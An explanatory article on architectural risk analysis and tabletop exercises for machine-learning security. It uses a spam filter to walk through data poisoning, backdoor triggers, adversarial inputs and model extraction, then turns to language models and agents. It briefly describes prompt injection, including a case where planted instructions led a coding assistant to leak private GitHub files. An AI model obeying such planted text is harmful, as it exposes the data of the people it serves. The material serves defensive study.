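# Architectural risk analysis and tabletop exercises for the security of machine-learning systems

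## What are architectural risk analysis and tabletop exercises?

Architectural risk analysis is a review of a system's design, done before or separately from any code review, to list what could go wrong in each part and in the system as a whole. A tabletop exercise is a meeting where people talk through threats to a system or organisation without touching real equipment. Software engineers developed architectural risk analysis around 2000. Tabletop exercises come from emergency planning, where staff use them to rehearse responses to fires and power failures. Security teams now apply both to machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

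People do both with diagrams, lists, cards and conversation. Neither requires attacking a system, and a design review can start before the system exists. But the results are judgements, and their value depends heavily on who took part.

### Bugs and flaws

Security engineers call any mistake in software a defect, and they sort defects into bugs and flaws. A bug is a mistake in the code. In a buffer overflow, for instance, a program copies input into a block of memory without checking that it fits, so an attacker can send input long enough to overwrite adjacent memory. A flaw is a mistake in the design, and it can exist even when the code implements that design perfectly. *Avoiding the Top 10 Software Security Design Flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014) describes services that recognise a user by network address, which is a flaw because several people may use the same address at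 different times and an attacker can fake one.

A flaw can even be an intended feature. Microsoft deliberately designed its Windows Metafile image format, which dates from the late 1980s, to let a picture file contain code that ran when a computer opened the picture. Attackers began using this feature to install malicious software around the end of 2005. They could do so because nobody had thought through what an attacker might do with it, not because a programmer had made a mistake.

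The distinction between bugs and flaws started an argument on a secure-coding mailing list in February 2006. Van Wyk, in *Bugs and flaws*, held that the repair is what matters in practice, since a couple of lines of code will often fix a bug, while a flaw may require a redesign. Williams (2006), in *Bugs and flaws*, pointed out that a single problem can exist in the requirements, the design and the code at once, since all of them are models of the same thing. He added that few teams update their design documents as they build. A reviewer who works only from those documents may therefore be reviewing a design that differs from the system the team built.

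Gary McGraw, the security engineer who did most to spread the distinction between design flaws and coding bugs, accepts that it is blurred. His slides, *How to Avoid the Top Ten Software Security Flaws*, show a range of defects and include a warning that sorting them into the two categories is "never very clean". Yet the same slides split the categories 50–50, and his book chapter on the method, InformIT's *The Role of Architectural Risk Analysis in Software Security*, opens with the claim that design flaws account for 50% of security problems. Because the categories are hard to separate, the number is best read as an experienced practitioner's estimate. It supports the modest conclusion that a team that only checks code will miss many security problems.

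### From patching holes to reviewing designs

In the 1990s, vendors usually secured software only after someone had broken it. Hackers found a hole, the press covered it, the vendor patched it, and the cycle repeated. Each patch closed one hole but didn't change the way of working that had produced it. Engineers came to call this "penetrate and patch", and *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa et al., 2020) likens it to a hamster wheel.

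McGraw's publication list (2026) includes a 1997 conference paper on why "we should scrap penetrate-and-patch" and a 2004 article with Denis Verdon on risk analysis in software design. Software security developed as a field between those dates. Its first books and university classes appeared in 2001, according to McGraw's *Software Security* (2004). Tools that scan code for known kinds of error then made real progress against bugs, and McGraw wrote in his column *Software [In]security* that it was therefore time to turn to design flaws. Scanners help much less with those. A scanner would find no faulty line of code, for instance, in the security company Black Duck's example of a service designed to accept any number of requests, at any speed, from any source.

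Automated search has become far stronger since then. The consultancy Software Improvement Group reports that by October 2, 2026, Anthropic's Claude models had flagged 29,439 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software. Outside firms had checked 6,123 of them and confirmed 92.7% as real bugs. Fixing the bugs is now the slow step, an old problem with patching that has grown much larger. The Institute for Critical Infrastructure Technology (ICIT) adds that the most capable models find attacks that chain several small weaknesses together, and it blames these chains on designs that left out security. Machines therefore no longer find only shallow mistakes, but someone still has to decide whether to patch one weakness in a chain or change the design that allowed it.

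### The Berryville argument

McGraw co-founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small research group in Virginia, in 2019. In their 2020 analysis, McGraw and colleagues argue that machine learning was repeating a pattern from the 1990s, in which researchers demonstrated a spectacular attack, the press covered it, and attention moved to the next one. In their view, much of the earlier security work dealt with protecting systems already in operation, and they wanted engineers to ask what could go wrong while still designing them. They also treated bad engineering as a security problem, arguing that an unreliable and fragile system cannot be secure.

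Their other reason is that failing to break a system with known attacks doesn't prove it secure. McGraw told Rik Farrow in a 2024 interview that people who draw that conclusion about a new system are fooling themselves. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning still held this view in 2026. Its *No Security Meter for AI* compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when the industry concentrated on buffer overflows and penetration testing (hiring people to break in). It identifies today's equivalents as prompt injection (planting text that a language model will read and treat as an instruction) and having a red team attack the model.

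This argument rests on an analogy, and the people making it have a stake in it. McGraw spent fifteen years as chief technology officer of Cigital, a software consultancy. Their claim that attack testing cannot show a system is secure is still sound, because a failed attack shows only that one attack failed. Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* summarises a report from the hacker conference DEF CON that reached a similar view for a different reason. It held that red teaming alone cannot protect AI systems, partly because the documentation of what models are supposed to do is fragmentary. Without a full description of what a model should do, testers can hardly tell a failure from intended behaviour. The claim that reviewing the design works better needs separate evidence.

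### How a machine-learning system comes to be

Google's neural translation system, which McGraw and colleagues use as an illustration, went through the usual stages.

1. **Collecting data.** Google gathered text, some of it from Wikipedia and news sites.
2. **Preparing it.** Engineers arranged the text as pairs of sentences in two languages, cut the words into smaller pieces, and set some pairs aside for testing.
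3. **Training.** A learning algorithm adjusted millions of numbers, called parameters, until the system's translations came close to those in the examples. The finished set of parameters is the main part of the model.
4. **Evaluation.** The engineers scored the model on the sentences they had set aside.
5. **Deployment and use.** Google put the model behind the Google Translate page, where the public types in sentences and gets translations back.

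Some systems keep learning while people use them. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from what people wrote on Twitter. Trolls taught it to produce racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it.

Tay shows the first way in which machine-learning systems differ from ordinary software, which is that their behaviour comes from data rather than written instructions. An attacker who wants to change what ordinary software does has to get at its instructions or find a mistake in them, but someone who can tamper with a machine-learning system's data can change what it does without touching the code. This is called data poisoning. Data can also cause failures without an attacker. One well-known image classifier seemed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow.

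Nobody could have found the snow detector by reading the program. A learning system's code describes how it learns, but what it has learned is stored in its parameters, and no one can simply read those to find the reason for an output. McGraw told Farrow that researchers know the theory and the code, "but we still don't know how they do what they do". This makes an attack harder to spot, because a strange output may result from sabotage or just from a quirk of the model.

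The usual quality check, scoring a model on test examples, does not close this gap. McGraw, Bonett and colleagues (2019) point out in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* that these examples normally come from the same pool as the training examples. A good score therefore does not guarantee how the model will behave on different data, and an attacker can choose inputs from the region where nobody has checked its behaviour. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* adds that two systems with similar abilities can attract different attacks, depending on how they are built and what they connect to.

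### Threat, risk, control and attack surface

A threat is something that might harm a system. Some authors use the word for the attacker and others for the attack. A risk is a way the system could be harmed, through an attacker's action or a flaw in its design. A control is a measure that makes a risk less likely or less damaging. For example, if a model keeps learning, engineers can periodically reset it to a known state so that an attacker has less time to corrupt it.

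The attack surface is all the places where an attacker can feed something into a system, change how it works or take information out. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts these places on the system's boundary. In machine learning, that boundary can extend to public sources of training data. In the translation example, a person who edits web pages to mislead the system is a threat, data poisoning is the risk, a check on where each sentence came from is a control, and the public web pages are part of the attack surface.

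Architectural risk analysis applies these notions in a fairly regular order, which McGraw sets out in the chapter at InformIT. The analysts read the design documents, argue about how the product works, and note where they disagree. They decide which attackers to consider (insiders, for instance), look for weak points, and review existing and planned controls. Then they estimate how likely each attack is to succeed and how much it would hurt the organisation, rank the risks accordingly, and recommend what to do. McGraw advises bringing in people from outside the design team, because designers make assumptions about their own system that they no longer notice.

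People use the names of these activities inconsistently. Threat modelling usually means the wider practice of asking what a team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did that well. McGraw and colleagues note that people sometimes call an architectural risk analysis a threat model. Black Duck quotes a practitioner, Sammy Migues, who treats threat modelling as the basic version and architectural risk analysis as the deeper one. Adam Shostack, who reviewed the Berryville analysis in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday*, sees little value in arguing over the terms. He reads the first part of that analysis, whose 78 risks he named the BIML-78, as an ordinary case of those four questions. It is simplest to follow him and count architectural risk analysis as one form of threat modelling.

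### Card games, scenario exercises and their neighbours

"Tabletop" refers to two very different activities. In a threat-modelling card game, such as Elevation of Privilege, each card names a threat, and players must connect it to a diagram of their own system. They are examining the system's design, not responding to an incident. In a scenario exercise, participants discuss how they would respond to a scripted incident as it unfolds. US agencies ran scenario exercises on AI incidents in 2024.

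NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* uses "tabletop exercise" only for the scenario kind. A facilitator presents an emergency and asks questions, and the staff discuss their roles, their decisions and how they would coordinate. According to *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the scenario stays fixed in the simplest version while the group works through a list of problems. In more advanced versions, new messages, called injects, keep changing the situation. According to Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026) in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, an inject might be a user's report of a suspicious email, an alert from a detection system or a news story, and a series of injects can compress an incident that would last weeks into a few hours. The aims they list include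 better teamwork but also meeting legal or contractual obligations, so readers can infer little about an organisation's motives from the fact that it held an exercise.

In an operational exercise, people use their real tools and procedures instead of describing what they would do. FEMA's examples range from a drill of a single procedure to a full-scale exercise that sends staff and equipment to a site. Some exercises fall between these two approaches. In what NIST calls a functional exercise, staff carry out their duties in a simulated environment, and students in the exercises that Vykopal and colleagues ran could answer simulated email and block traffic on a simulated firewall. NIST reserves "test" for measuring whether equipment or a procedure works, for example by cutting the power to a system. A red team is a group with permission to attack an organisation's systems to test their defences.

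Suppose someone has planted false translations on web pages that a translation service learns from. Architectural risk analysis and a tabletop exercise would each help the company that runs the service with a different question.

| Activity | What people do | A question they can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Architectural risk analysis | Go through the design part by part and rank the risks | Where does text that outsiders can change enter the system, and how much does that matter next to the other risks? |
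| Threat-modelling card game | Match threat cards to a diagram of their own system | Can the people who built the service see for themselves where someone could plant the text? |
| Scenario exercise | Discuss their response as injects arrive | Who has the authority to withdraw the service, and does everyone in the room agree on that? |
| Operational exercise | Carry out the response with real tools | Can the staff restore last month's model, and how many hours do they need? |
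| Red-team attack | Try to break in or mislead the system | Can this group of attackers get false text past the company's checks today? |

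## How does the analysis find where a machine-learning system can be attacked?

For their 2020 analysis, McGraw and colleagues drew a generic machine-learning system with nine components and asked what could go wrong in each. They then added the risks that arise only in the system as a whole, suggested controls, and chose the ten risks they considered most important. They used a generic system so that engineers elsewhere could start from their results. They write that every real design deserves its own analysis, but that a risk to the generic system will almost certainly apply to a specific one too.

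### Drawing the system

Arrows in the diagram show how information flows between the components. Four components are processes: dataset assembly, the learning algorithm, evaluation, and the inference algorithm, which runs the finished model on new input. The other five are raw data, datasets, inputs, the model and outputs. Because the diagram treats data as separate components, an analyst has to ask the same questions about a folder of training examples as about the program that learns from it.

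An email spam filter is a useful example for this analysis because spammers and researchers have been attacking such filters for years. Suppose a company runs one filter for all its staff. It trains the filter on messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate, and retrains it every week on the mail that has arrived since. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) studied this arrangement using SpamBayes, a free filter.

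The table matches the filter to the nine components and gives the number of risks McGraw and colleagues list under each. They label each risk with its component, its number within that component, and a short name.

| Component | In the spam filter | Risks listed | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw data | All the mail that reaches the company | 13 | Spammers write part of the data (`raw:2:trustworthiness`) |
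| 2. Dataset assembly | Cutting messages into words and labelling them | 8 | Someone labels messages falsely (`assembly:2:annotation`) |
| 3. Datasets | The labelled mail for training and testing | 7 | An attacker sends mail that spoils the training (`data:1:poisoning`) |
| 4. Learning algorithm | The procedure that works out how strongly each word suggests spam | 11 | Regular retraining lets an attacker push the filter off course bit by bit (`alg:1:online`) |
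| 5. Evaluation | Scoring the filter on mail it has not seen | 7 | The test mail differs from the mail the company really gets (`eval:2:bad eval data`) |
| 6. Inputs | Each new message | 5 | A spammer adds innocent words to a message (`input:1:adversarial examples`) |
| 7. Model | The finished set of word scores | 5 | A downloaded model contains a hidden trigger (`model:2:Trojan`) |
| 8. Inference algorithm | The program that scores a message and applies the cut-offs | 6 | The score tells a spammer how close a message came to passing (`inference:3:confidence scores`) |
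| 9. Outputs | The verdict that sends a message to a folder | 7 | An attacker changes the verdict on its way to the mailbox (`output:1:direct`) |
| Whole system | The filter, the mail server and the staff | 10 | Staff see so many false alarms that they ignore the filter (`system:6:cry wolf`) |
| Total | | 79 | |

### Asking what can go wrong in each part

A spammer can write part of a spam filter's raw data without breaking into the system, just by sending email, so the company can't trust that data. The staff's legitimate mail poses a different risk, `raw:1:data confidentiality`, because a model trained on private messages may keep traces of them.

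Attackers can also corrupt the labels a spam filter learns from. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to skew Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

Nelson and colleagues found a way to ruin a filter even when every label is correct. SpamBayes gives each word a score based on the share of spam messages that contain it, *s*, and the share of legitimate messages that contain it, *h*:

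score = *s* / (*s* + *h*)

A score near 0 suggests legitimate mail and a score near 1 suggests spam. Suppose the company has 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "agenda" appears in 200 legitimate messages and 20 spam messages. Its score is 0.09. An attacker then sends 101 emails that each contain an entire English dictionary. When the company correctly labels them as spam and retrains the filter, the score of "agenda" rises to 0.37. The scores of rare words rise much more. If "theodolite" appeared in five legitimate messages and no spam, its score rises from 0 to 0.95.

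SpamBayes moves the scores of rarely seen words toward neutral, then combines the strongest word scores into one score for the whole message. Since the attack raises the score of nearly every English word, ordinary mail starts to look like spam. In an experiment with 10,000 training messages, Nelson and colleagues found that after 101 attack emails, most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter. A code review would not have helped, because SpamBayes worked as its programmers intended and the attack emails really were spam.

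The same method can hide particular messages. A contractor could send a company spam containing the names of a rival, its products and its employees, so that the company's filter later treats the rival's bid as spam. Nelson and colleagues simulated an attacker who sent 300 emails and guessed only 30% of the words in the target message. The attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the target messages, though they tested only 20.

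Someone with access to the stored data can attack a model just by deleting or copying existing records. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) describes such attacks on a text-message filter. An attack on what the filter learned about the word "send" needed ten deletions or copies, equal to 0.9% of the training set. McGraw and colleagues cover this kind of access under `data:4:storage`, where they tell engineers to ask who can reach the data and why.

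A spam filter's good test results can mislead if the test mail looks nothing like the company's own. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) trained filters on one collection of messages and tested them on another, using business email, messages from a mailing list for linguists, and phone texts. They found that the filters were vulnerable to such mismatches. They describe the mismatches as a simulation of data poisoning, but nobody tampered with the data, so the experiment is better evidence for `eval:2:bad eval data`.

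Once the filter is running, a spammer can also alter the message itself. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) reviews earlier experiments of this kind. Lowd and Meek found that adding a fairly small number of innocent words could get about half of all blocked spam past a filter. An algorithm called DeepWordBug, which makes small changes to individual characters, cut a filter's accuracy on business email from 99% to 40%.

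Filters that use language models share this weakness. Tang and Li looked for words that fooled a simpler filter and added them to spam. Filters based on two older language models, GPT2 and BERT, were also vulnerable to these words, so an attacker doesn't need access to the target filter. But Tang and Li limited their filters to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) per message, so words added near the start may have worked partly by pushing the spam past that limit.

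The model itself becomes a risk when a company gets it from someone else. *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* (2023) shows how an attacker could prepare such a model by adding a chosen piece of text, the trigger, to a tenth of the training spam and relabeling those messages as legitimate. The filter then learns to associate the trigger with legitimate mail. It can still classify other messages normally, so its new owner has little reason to suspect it.

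SpamBayes also has two cut-offs that its users can adjust. By default, it treats a message that scores up to 0.15 as legitimate and one above 0.9 as spam, and labels anything in between "unsure". An attacker who raised the lower cut-off after testing would get more spam into inboxes without changing the model. McGraw and colleagues list this risk as `inference:3:hyperparameters`. Legitimate messages wrongly marked as spam can go unnoticed for a long time because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, people rarely look in their spam folder.

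### Risks that belong to no single part

A component-by-component review can miss problems that arise between components, so McGraw and colleagues added ten system-wide risks. One is that a component raises so many false alarms that people start ignoring it. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes exploits this risk by making the filter mark so much legitimate mail as spam that users switch it off, which lets the spammer's messages through.

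Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) describes a weakness in a commercial spam filter that came from two systems working together. The filter wrote spam scores into each message's header, the technical lines most people never see. When a spammer wrote to an address that didn't exist, the customer's mail server could bounce the message back, header included. The spammer could collect the scores, use them to train a copy of the filter, and study the copy to learn how to write spam that would score well. Neither scoring messages nor bouncing undeliverable mail looks dangerous on its own, so to find the leak, an analyst would have had to follow a message through both systems and back to the sender.

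Proofpoint rated the problem 3.7 out of 10, which is low. It pointed out that the leaked score was only an intermediate one, that the company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that the vast majority of its customers also used a second detection engine, which spammers could not copy in this way. Proofpoint had an interest in playing down the flaw, but an analyst would need these facts to judge how much the leak mattered to a particular customer.

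### Counting the risks

McGraw and colleagues count 78 risks, but their text lists 79. The difference comes from the inference component, where two separate risks, `inference:3:hyperparameters` and `inference:3:confidence scores`, are both numbered 3. McGraw's 2021 slides count five inference risks instead of six, which gives the total of 78. The duplicate number does not harm the analysis, but a team that tracks its work by label should renumber one of the two risks.

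The counts are a poor measure of how dangerous each component is, because some problems appear several times. For example, McGraw and colleagues list the feedback loop, in which a system's output returns as its own input, under raw data, inputs and outputs. They cite a rumour that Google Translate once learned from web pages it had translated itself. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's later list for large language models has 81 risks, according to its *BIML Results*.

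### Attaching controls

After listing the risks for a component, McGraw and colleagues suggest controls, some for the component generally and others for a single risk. They recommend checking data automatically for odd values before training, keeping datasets under version control so that engineers can trace every change, and using several different sensors so that an attacker can't easily deceive them all. They also warn that controls can create risks. For example, engineers can use a log of the questions people put to a model to detect whether the model is leaking private information, but the log may itself contain private information.

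The analysis contains only 26 controls for its 79 risks. Nine of the controls are for raw data, and none are for outputs or system-wide risks. Adversarial examples and data poisoning, which head the list of the most important risks, have no control of their own, although the general advice on checking data helps against poisoning. McGraw told a reporter that the work was more about identifying risks than fixing them. "Identifying the risks is more than half the battle," he says in Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems*, because engineers who know the risks can more easily design around them.

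The company with the spam filter would therefore have to look elsewhere for detailed controls. Bursztein recommends countering false labels by limiting how many examples each user can contribute. He also suggests running a newly trained filter alongside the old one to see how much has changed, and launching it only once it correctly sorts a fixed set of known attacks and normal mail. Nelson and colleagues tested a control that measures how each message would affect the filter and leaves out any that would make it much worse. Hotoğlu and colleagues report that this blocked the dictionary attacks completely, but that attacks aimed at particular messages remained hard to stop. A risk such as `data:1:poisoning` may need more than one control, depending on what the attacker wants.

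### Six types of attack

McGraw and colleagues distinguish risks from attacks because one attack may exploit several risks together. They sort attacks into six types, based on whether the attacker wants to change the system's behaviour or extract information from it, and whether the attack concerns the training data, the input or the model.

| | Training data | Input | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manipulate** | Publish false figures to mislead a program that forecasts prices | Alter a stop sign so that an image classifier takes it for a speed limit sign | Publish a free model with hidden behaviour and wait for others to adopt it |
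| **Extract** | Question a model to find out whether it learned from a certain person's records | Infer details of a patient's medical record from the dose that a model recommends | Question a model until its answers are enough to build a copy |

Manipulating data and manipulating input can look identical in a system that keeps learning, because a spammer's email may be an input today and part of the training data next week. McGraw and colleagues separate the two by their effect. Input manipulation changes how the system handles the malicious message itself, while data manipulation changes how it handles later messages. The difference matters to the company because it can deal with a misclassified email by moving it, but it may have to retrain a poisoned filter.

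Attackers can also combine types of attack. The spammer who copies Proofpoint's filter carries out model extraction and then uses the copy to plan input manipulation. McGraw and colleagues had described the general case, in which attackers who have a copy of a secret model can use methods that require full knowledge of how the model works.

When McGraw and colleagues published an earlier version of the grid in 2019, they found few examples of model manipulation in the literature. They included it anyway because developers often build on models that others have released. One advantage of a grid over a list of known attacks is that an analyst has to consider all six boxes, even those with no known examples. The boundaries between boxes are partly a matter of choice. The NIST taxonomy (2025), for instance, classes model extraction as an attack on privacy, together with methods for recovering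 training data.

### Three attack surfaces

The analysis also distinguishes three attack surfaces, which lie at different distances from the system's behaviour.

Deployment is the stage closest to the attacker. It includes the finished model, the software that runs it, and the supporting servers. An attacker can often study a deployed system for as long as they like. For example, they can keep sending messages to a spam filter and watch which ones get through.

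Engineering comes one step earlier, when staff prepare the data, train the model and evaluate it. Anyone who interferes at this stage can determine how the finished system behaves, and sensitive data may also be most exposed here. The company would have to protect its stored mail and the accounts of the people who train the filter.

Data sources are the furthest from the system's behaviour, but McGraw and colleagues think they may be particularly easy for an attacker to manipulate unnoticed. By the time a mail filter starts misjudging messages, the training messages responsible may be weeks old and buried among thousands of others. An insider can also avoid notice by poisoning a little of the data.

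Whether defenders notice the tampering depends on what they measure. In the experiments on SpamBayes, 204 dictionary emails made up only 2% of the messages, so someone counting messages might well have overlooked them. But the emails were so long that together they contained between six and seven times as many words as all the original mail, and a simple check on size would have exposed them. McGraw and colleagues advise engineers to ask what fraction of the training data an attacker can control, and in this example the answer is very different when counted in words rather than messages.

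McGraw and colleagues acknowledge that their division into three surfaces works less well for systems that learn in use, which they consider harder to secure. An email filter that never learned from incoming mail would keep its data sources well apart from its deployment, but weekly retraining on that mail lets any outsider who can send an email reach both at once.

### The top ten

McGraw and colleagues then looked at the system as a whole and chose ten risks as the most important:

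1. Adversarial examples: an attacker changes an input, often very slightly, so that the system misjudges it.
2. Data poisoning: an attacker tampers with the data that the system learns from.
3. Online system manipulation: an attacker gradually retrains a system that keeps learning in use.
4. Transfer learning attack: a team builds on a ready-made model that an attacker has compromised or that doesn't suit the task.
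5. Data confidentiality: an attacker gets private training data out of the finished model.
6. Data trustworthiness: the sources of data are unreliable, unsuitable or open to tampering.
7. Reproducibility: developers describe their results so poorly that nobody can repeat and check them.
8. Overfitting: the model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones.
9. Encoding integrity: the way people select and prepare the data distorts what the model learns.
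10. Output integrity: an attacker changes the system's answer before it reaches the people or programs that rely on it.

Some of these risks are deliberate attacks, and others are design flaws that well-meaning engineers introduce. McGraw and colleagues don't classify each of the ten this way. Judging by their descriptions, problems with reproducibility, overfitting and encoding integrity don't require an attacker, problems with data trustworthiness may or may not involve one, and the other six risks mostly concern attacks. To illustrate a flaw in encoding, they imagine an image classifier that also receives the technical data attached to each photo. If all the dogs come from professional stock photos and most of the cats from Facebook memes, the model may learn to recognise the source of the picture instead of the animal.

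Flaws like these belong in a security review partly because attackers can exploit them. For instance, an overfitted model is especially easy to fool with small changes to its input. In his 2023 slides, McGraw explains that the institute prefers the term "machine learning security" to the more common "adversarial machine learning" because "adversarial" implies an attacker, and a system can have security risks without one.

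McGraw and colleagues ranked the risks by judgement. They publish no estimates of how likely each risk is or how much damage it would do, and a generic system has no owner whose losses they could estimate. They put adversarial examples first, though they complain that the subject gets so much attention that it crowds out everything else. The entries in the top ten refer back to all nine components but to none of the ten system-wide risks, so a team using only the short list could easily miss a leak like the one through bounced mail.

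A company should therefore make its own ranking. For the spam filter, adversarial examples and poisoning would stay near the top, since spammers already use both. Transfer learning would drop off the list if the company trained its filter from scratch. Output integrity might matter little for advertisements but a lot if the company receives bids or legal notices by email.

### Why data come before the algorithm

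McGraw and colleagues call data the most important aspect of a machine-learning system to secure. They think the learning algorithm presents far less risk, although it is technically central to the system. Their main reason is that the data determine what the system does, so an attacker who corrupts a public data source can compromise the system before training begins. Confidential data pose another problem because a trained model retains some of what it learned from them, even if the original files are locked away.

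In Dark Reading's *Expert Insights*, McGraw estimated that the data for training, testing and operating a system account for 60% or more of its security risk. He presents the figure as his own view, and it is best read as a rough statement of priorities. It doesn't come from counting entries in the BIML-78, where raw data, dataset assembly and datasets make up 28 of the 79 entries, or 35%, and adding evaluation and inputs brings the share to 51%. The learning algorithm has 11 entries, the second-longest list of any component.

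The spam filter supports much of the argument, since attackers ruined SpamBayes without touching its code. But the dictionary attack also depended on the algorithm, which scores each word separately, regardless of the words around it. Hotoğlu and colleagues describe a filter by Jorgensen and colleagues that divides each message into segments before classifying it. Its designers found it more robust when spammers add innocent words. The same malicious data can do more or less damage depending on how a system learns, so an analyst has to consider the data and the learning algorithm together.

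In 2026 the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning still recommended "cleaning up our WHAT piles", meaning the collections of examples that models learn from.

### Ten design principles

The second part of the analysis adapts ten principles from *Building Secure Software*, a 2001 book by John Viega and McGraw that drew on work by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder in the 1970s: secure the weakest link, build several layers of defence, fail securely, grant only the access that each task requires, divide the system into compartments, keep it simple, promote privacy, remember that secrets are hard to hide, be reluctant to trust, and use community resources. McGraw and colleagues illustrate the first principle with robbers who choose a convenience store over a bank because it is easier to rob, even though it holds less money. In a machine-learning system, the weakest link may be a public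 website that supplies training data. McGraw and colleagues admit that the list is incomplete and that the principles sometimes conflict. For example, each new layer of defence makes a system more complicated, and machine-learning systems are already hard to keep simple. Failing securely is also difficult, because a system that reports its confidence helps honest users spot doubtful answers but also helps attackers improve their next attempt. Proofpoint's customers faced this choice, since they used the scores in the headers to see how the filter had judged their mail. The company told them they could remove the scores without making the filter less effective, and left the decision to them.

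## How is the analysis applied to language models and AI agents?

The company with the spam filter could inspect every part of it because its own staff had trained it. Companies that use a large language model can rarely do this, because they usually build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that a vendor such as OpenAI or Google has trained on an enormous amount of text. They see only the model's inputs and outputs.

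In January 2024, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning published *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models*, which adapts its earlier work to language models. The analysis lists 81 risks and identifies the ten most important. In Decipher's interview *Gary McGraw*, McGraw explains that when he and his colleagues redrew their diagram for language models, four of the nine components were inside a black box. The vendor had already decided what to train on, how to divide up the data, and when the model was good enough. Anyone who rents the model accepts those decisions, usually without knowing what they are. McGraw and colleagues place 23 of the 81 risks inside the black box.

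### Inside the black box

McGraw described the hidden work to Farrow as three stages of learning. In the first, the model learns to predict the next piece of text from a huge amount of unlabeled text scraped from the internet. In the second, called fine-tuning, people show the model what kind of output they want, and training adjusts its parameters further. In the third, the vendor writes instructions that steer each conversation without changing the parameters.

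Recursive pollution is first in the new top ten, though that ranking is open to dispute. Models produce text with errors, people put the text online, and later models learn from it. The 2020 analysis included this feedback loop but left it out of its top ten.

Rare information can also disappear when a model learns from another model's output. Suppose one medical article in 1,000 mentions an unusual side effect, and a model writes 500 new articles, each with the same 1-in-1,000 chance of mentioning it. There is a 61% chance (0.999^500) that none of them does. If so, a second model trained only on those articles would know nothing about the side effect. Real training data mix human and machine text, so the loss would be slower, but McGraw is describing the same process when he says that the subtle points experts argue about are the first to disappear.

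Data debt is the second risk on the list. A vendor that scrapes the internet also collects falsehoods, abuse and deliberately poisoned data, and there is too much material for anyone to check. McGraw and Farrow also discuss the risks of improper use (giving a model a job it doesn't suit), prompt manipulation (roughly the language-model version of adversarial examples), poisoned data, and disputes over who owns the data.

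Encoding integrity also comes up again, but in the 2020 analysis it referred to distortions that people introduce when they prepare data. A language model learns most of its representation during training, so there may be no human choice for a reviewer to question.

### Should governments regulate the vendors?

McGraw and colleagues think governments should regulate foundation models. They argue that customers can't manage risks they can't see, and can't avoid them by choosing a better vendor because there are no useful measures for comparing models (summary quoted in a jmason.ie post, 2024). Few companies can build their own model. In *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off*, McGraw, Geer and Figueroa (2024) put the cost of training one from scratch at around $100 million and say that owners of large text collections have begun to restrict access to them, which they call data feudalism.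 Since McGraw also rejects the idea that testing can show a finished model to be secure, he sees the vendor as the only party that can deal with the 23 risks, and the law as the only way to make it do so.

McGraw and colleagues most want vendors to disclose what went into a model and how they fine-tuned it, which McGraw compares to listing the ingredients on a can of food. The 2024 analysis gives regulators a suggestion for each of the 23 risks. In its press release, *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024), BIML says that rules for the companies that use the models should come only after rules for the models themselves. In a passage quoted in Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024), McGraw and colleagues call it "folly" to control how people use these models without controlling how vendors design them.

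The European Union now requires makers of the most capable models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains. But the scope of this duty is unclear, and LawAI thinks this may be one reason OpenAI did not report one of its incidents. Even with such reporting, a customer would learn much less from an incident report than from a list of what went into the model.

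A critic could agree with McGraw and colleagues about the customer's position and still doubt that disclosure would help much. McGraw conceded to Farrow that labelling the data would give people some idea of what the machine had become, but wouldn't explain how it works. Even with full disclosure, a company couldn't predict what the model would do with a particular email. It would need some protection that works even when the model misbehaves, and with that in place, knowing what went into the model would matter less.

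*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the model as an untrusted component. It makes no assumptions about how well the model resists manipulation and relies on limits around it, such as which files it can open and where it can send data. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) give a reason to focus on the system around the model. They argue that the danger comes less from any single action than from the way tools and data combine. In one case they cite, planted instructions caused a coding assistant to read private files on the code-sharing site GitHub and publish their contents, a risk that a list of the model's training data would not have revealed.

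McGraw, Geer and Figueroa welcome OLMo, a project that has opened a language model to inspection by releasing the data, tools and models from every stage of building it. However, McGraw says in TechTarget's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models* that the risks exist in open and closed models alike.

The critic's reply works much better for a model's actions than for its answers. Ordinary software can block a model's request to open a file or send a payment, but it can't check whether the model's summary of a contract is accurate, or whether the model favours one supplier because of something in its training data. Companies that rely on a model's judgement therefore have good reason to want the disclosure McGraw asks for. With or without that disclosure, a company that lets a model act needs to limit what it can do.

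### An agent that can change orders

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next and does it through tools, such as a search engine or a database. Suppose an office furniture company uses an agent for customer service. The agent reads customers' emails, searches the company's documents for answers, and can change orders through the order tool, a small conventional program that writes to the order database.

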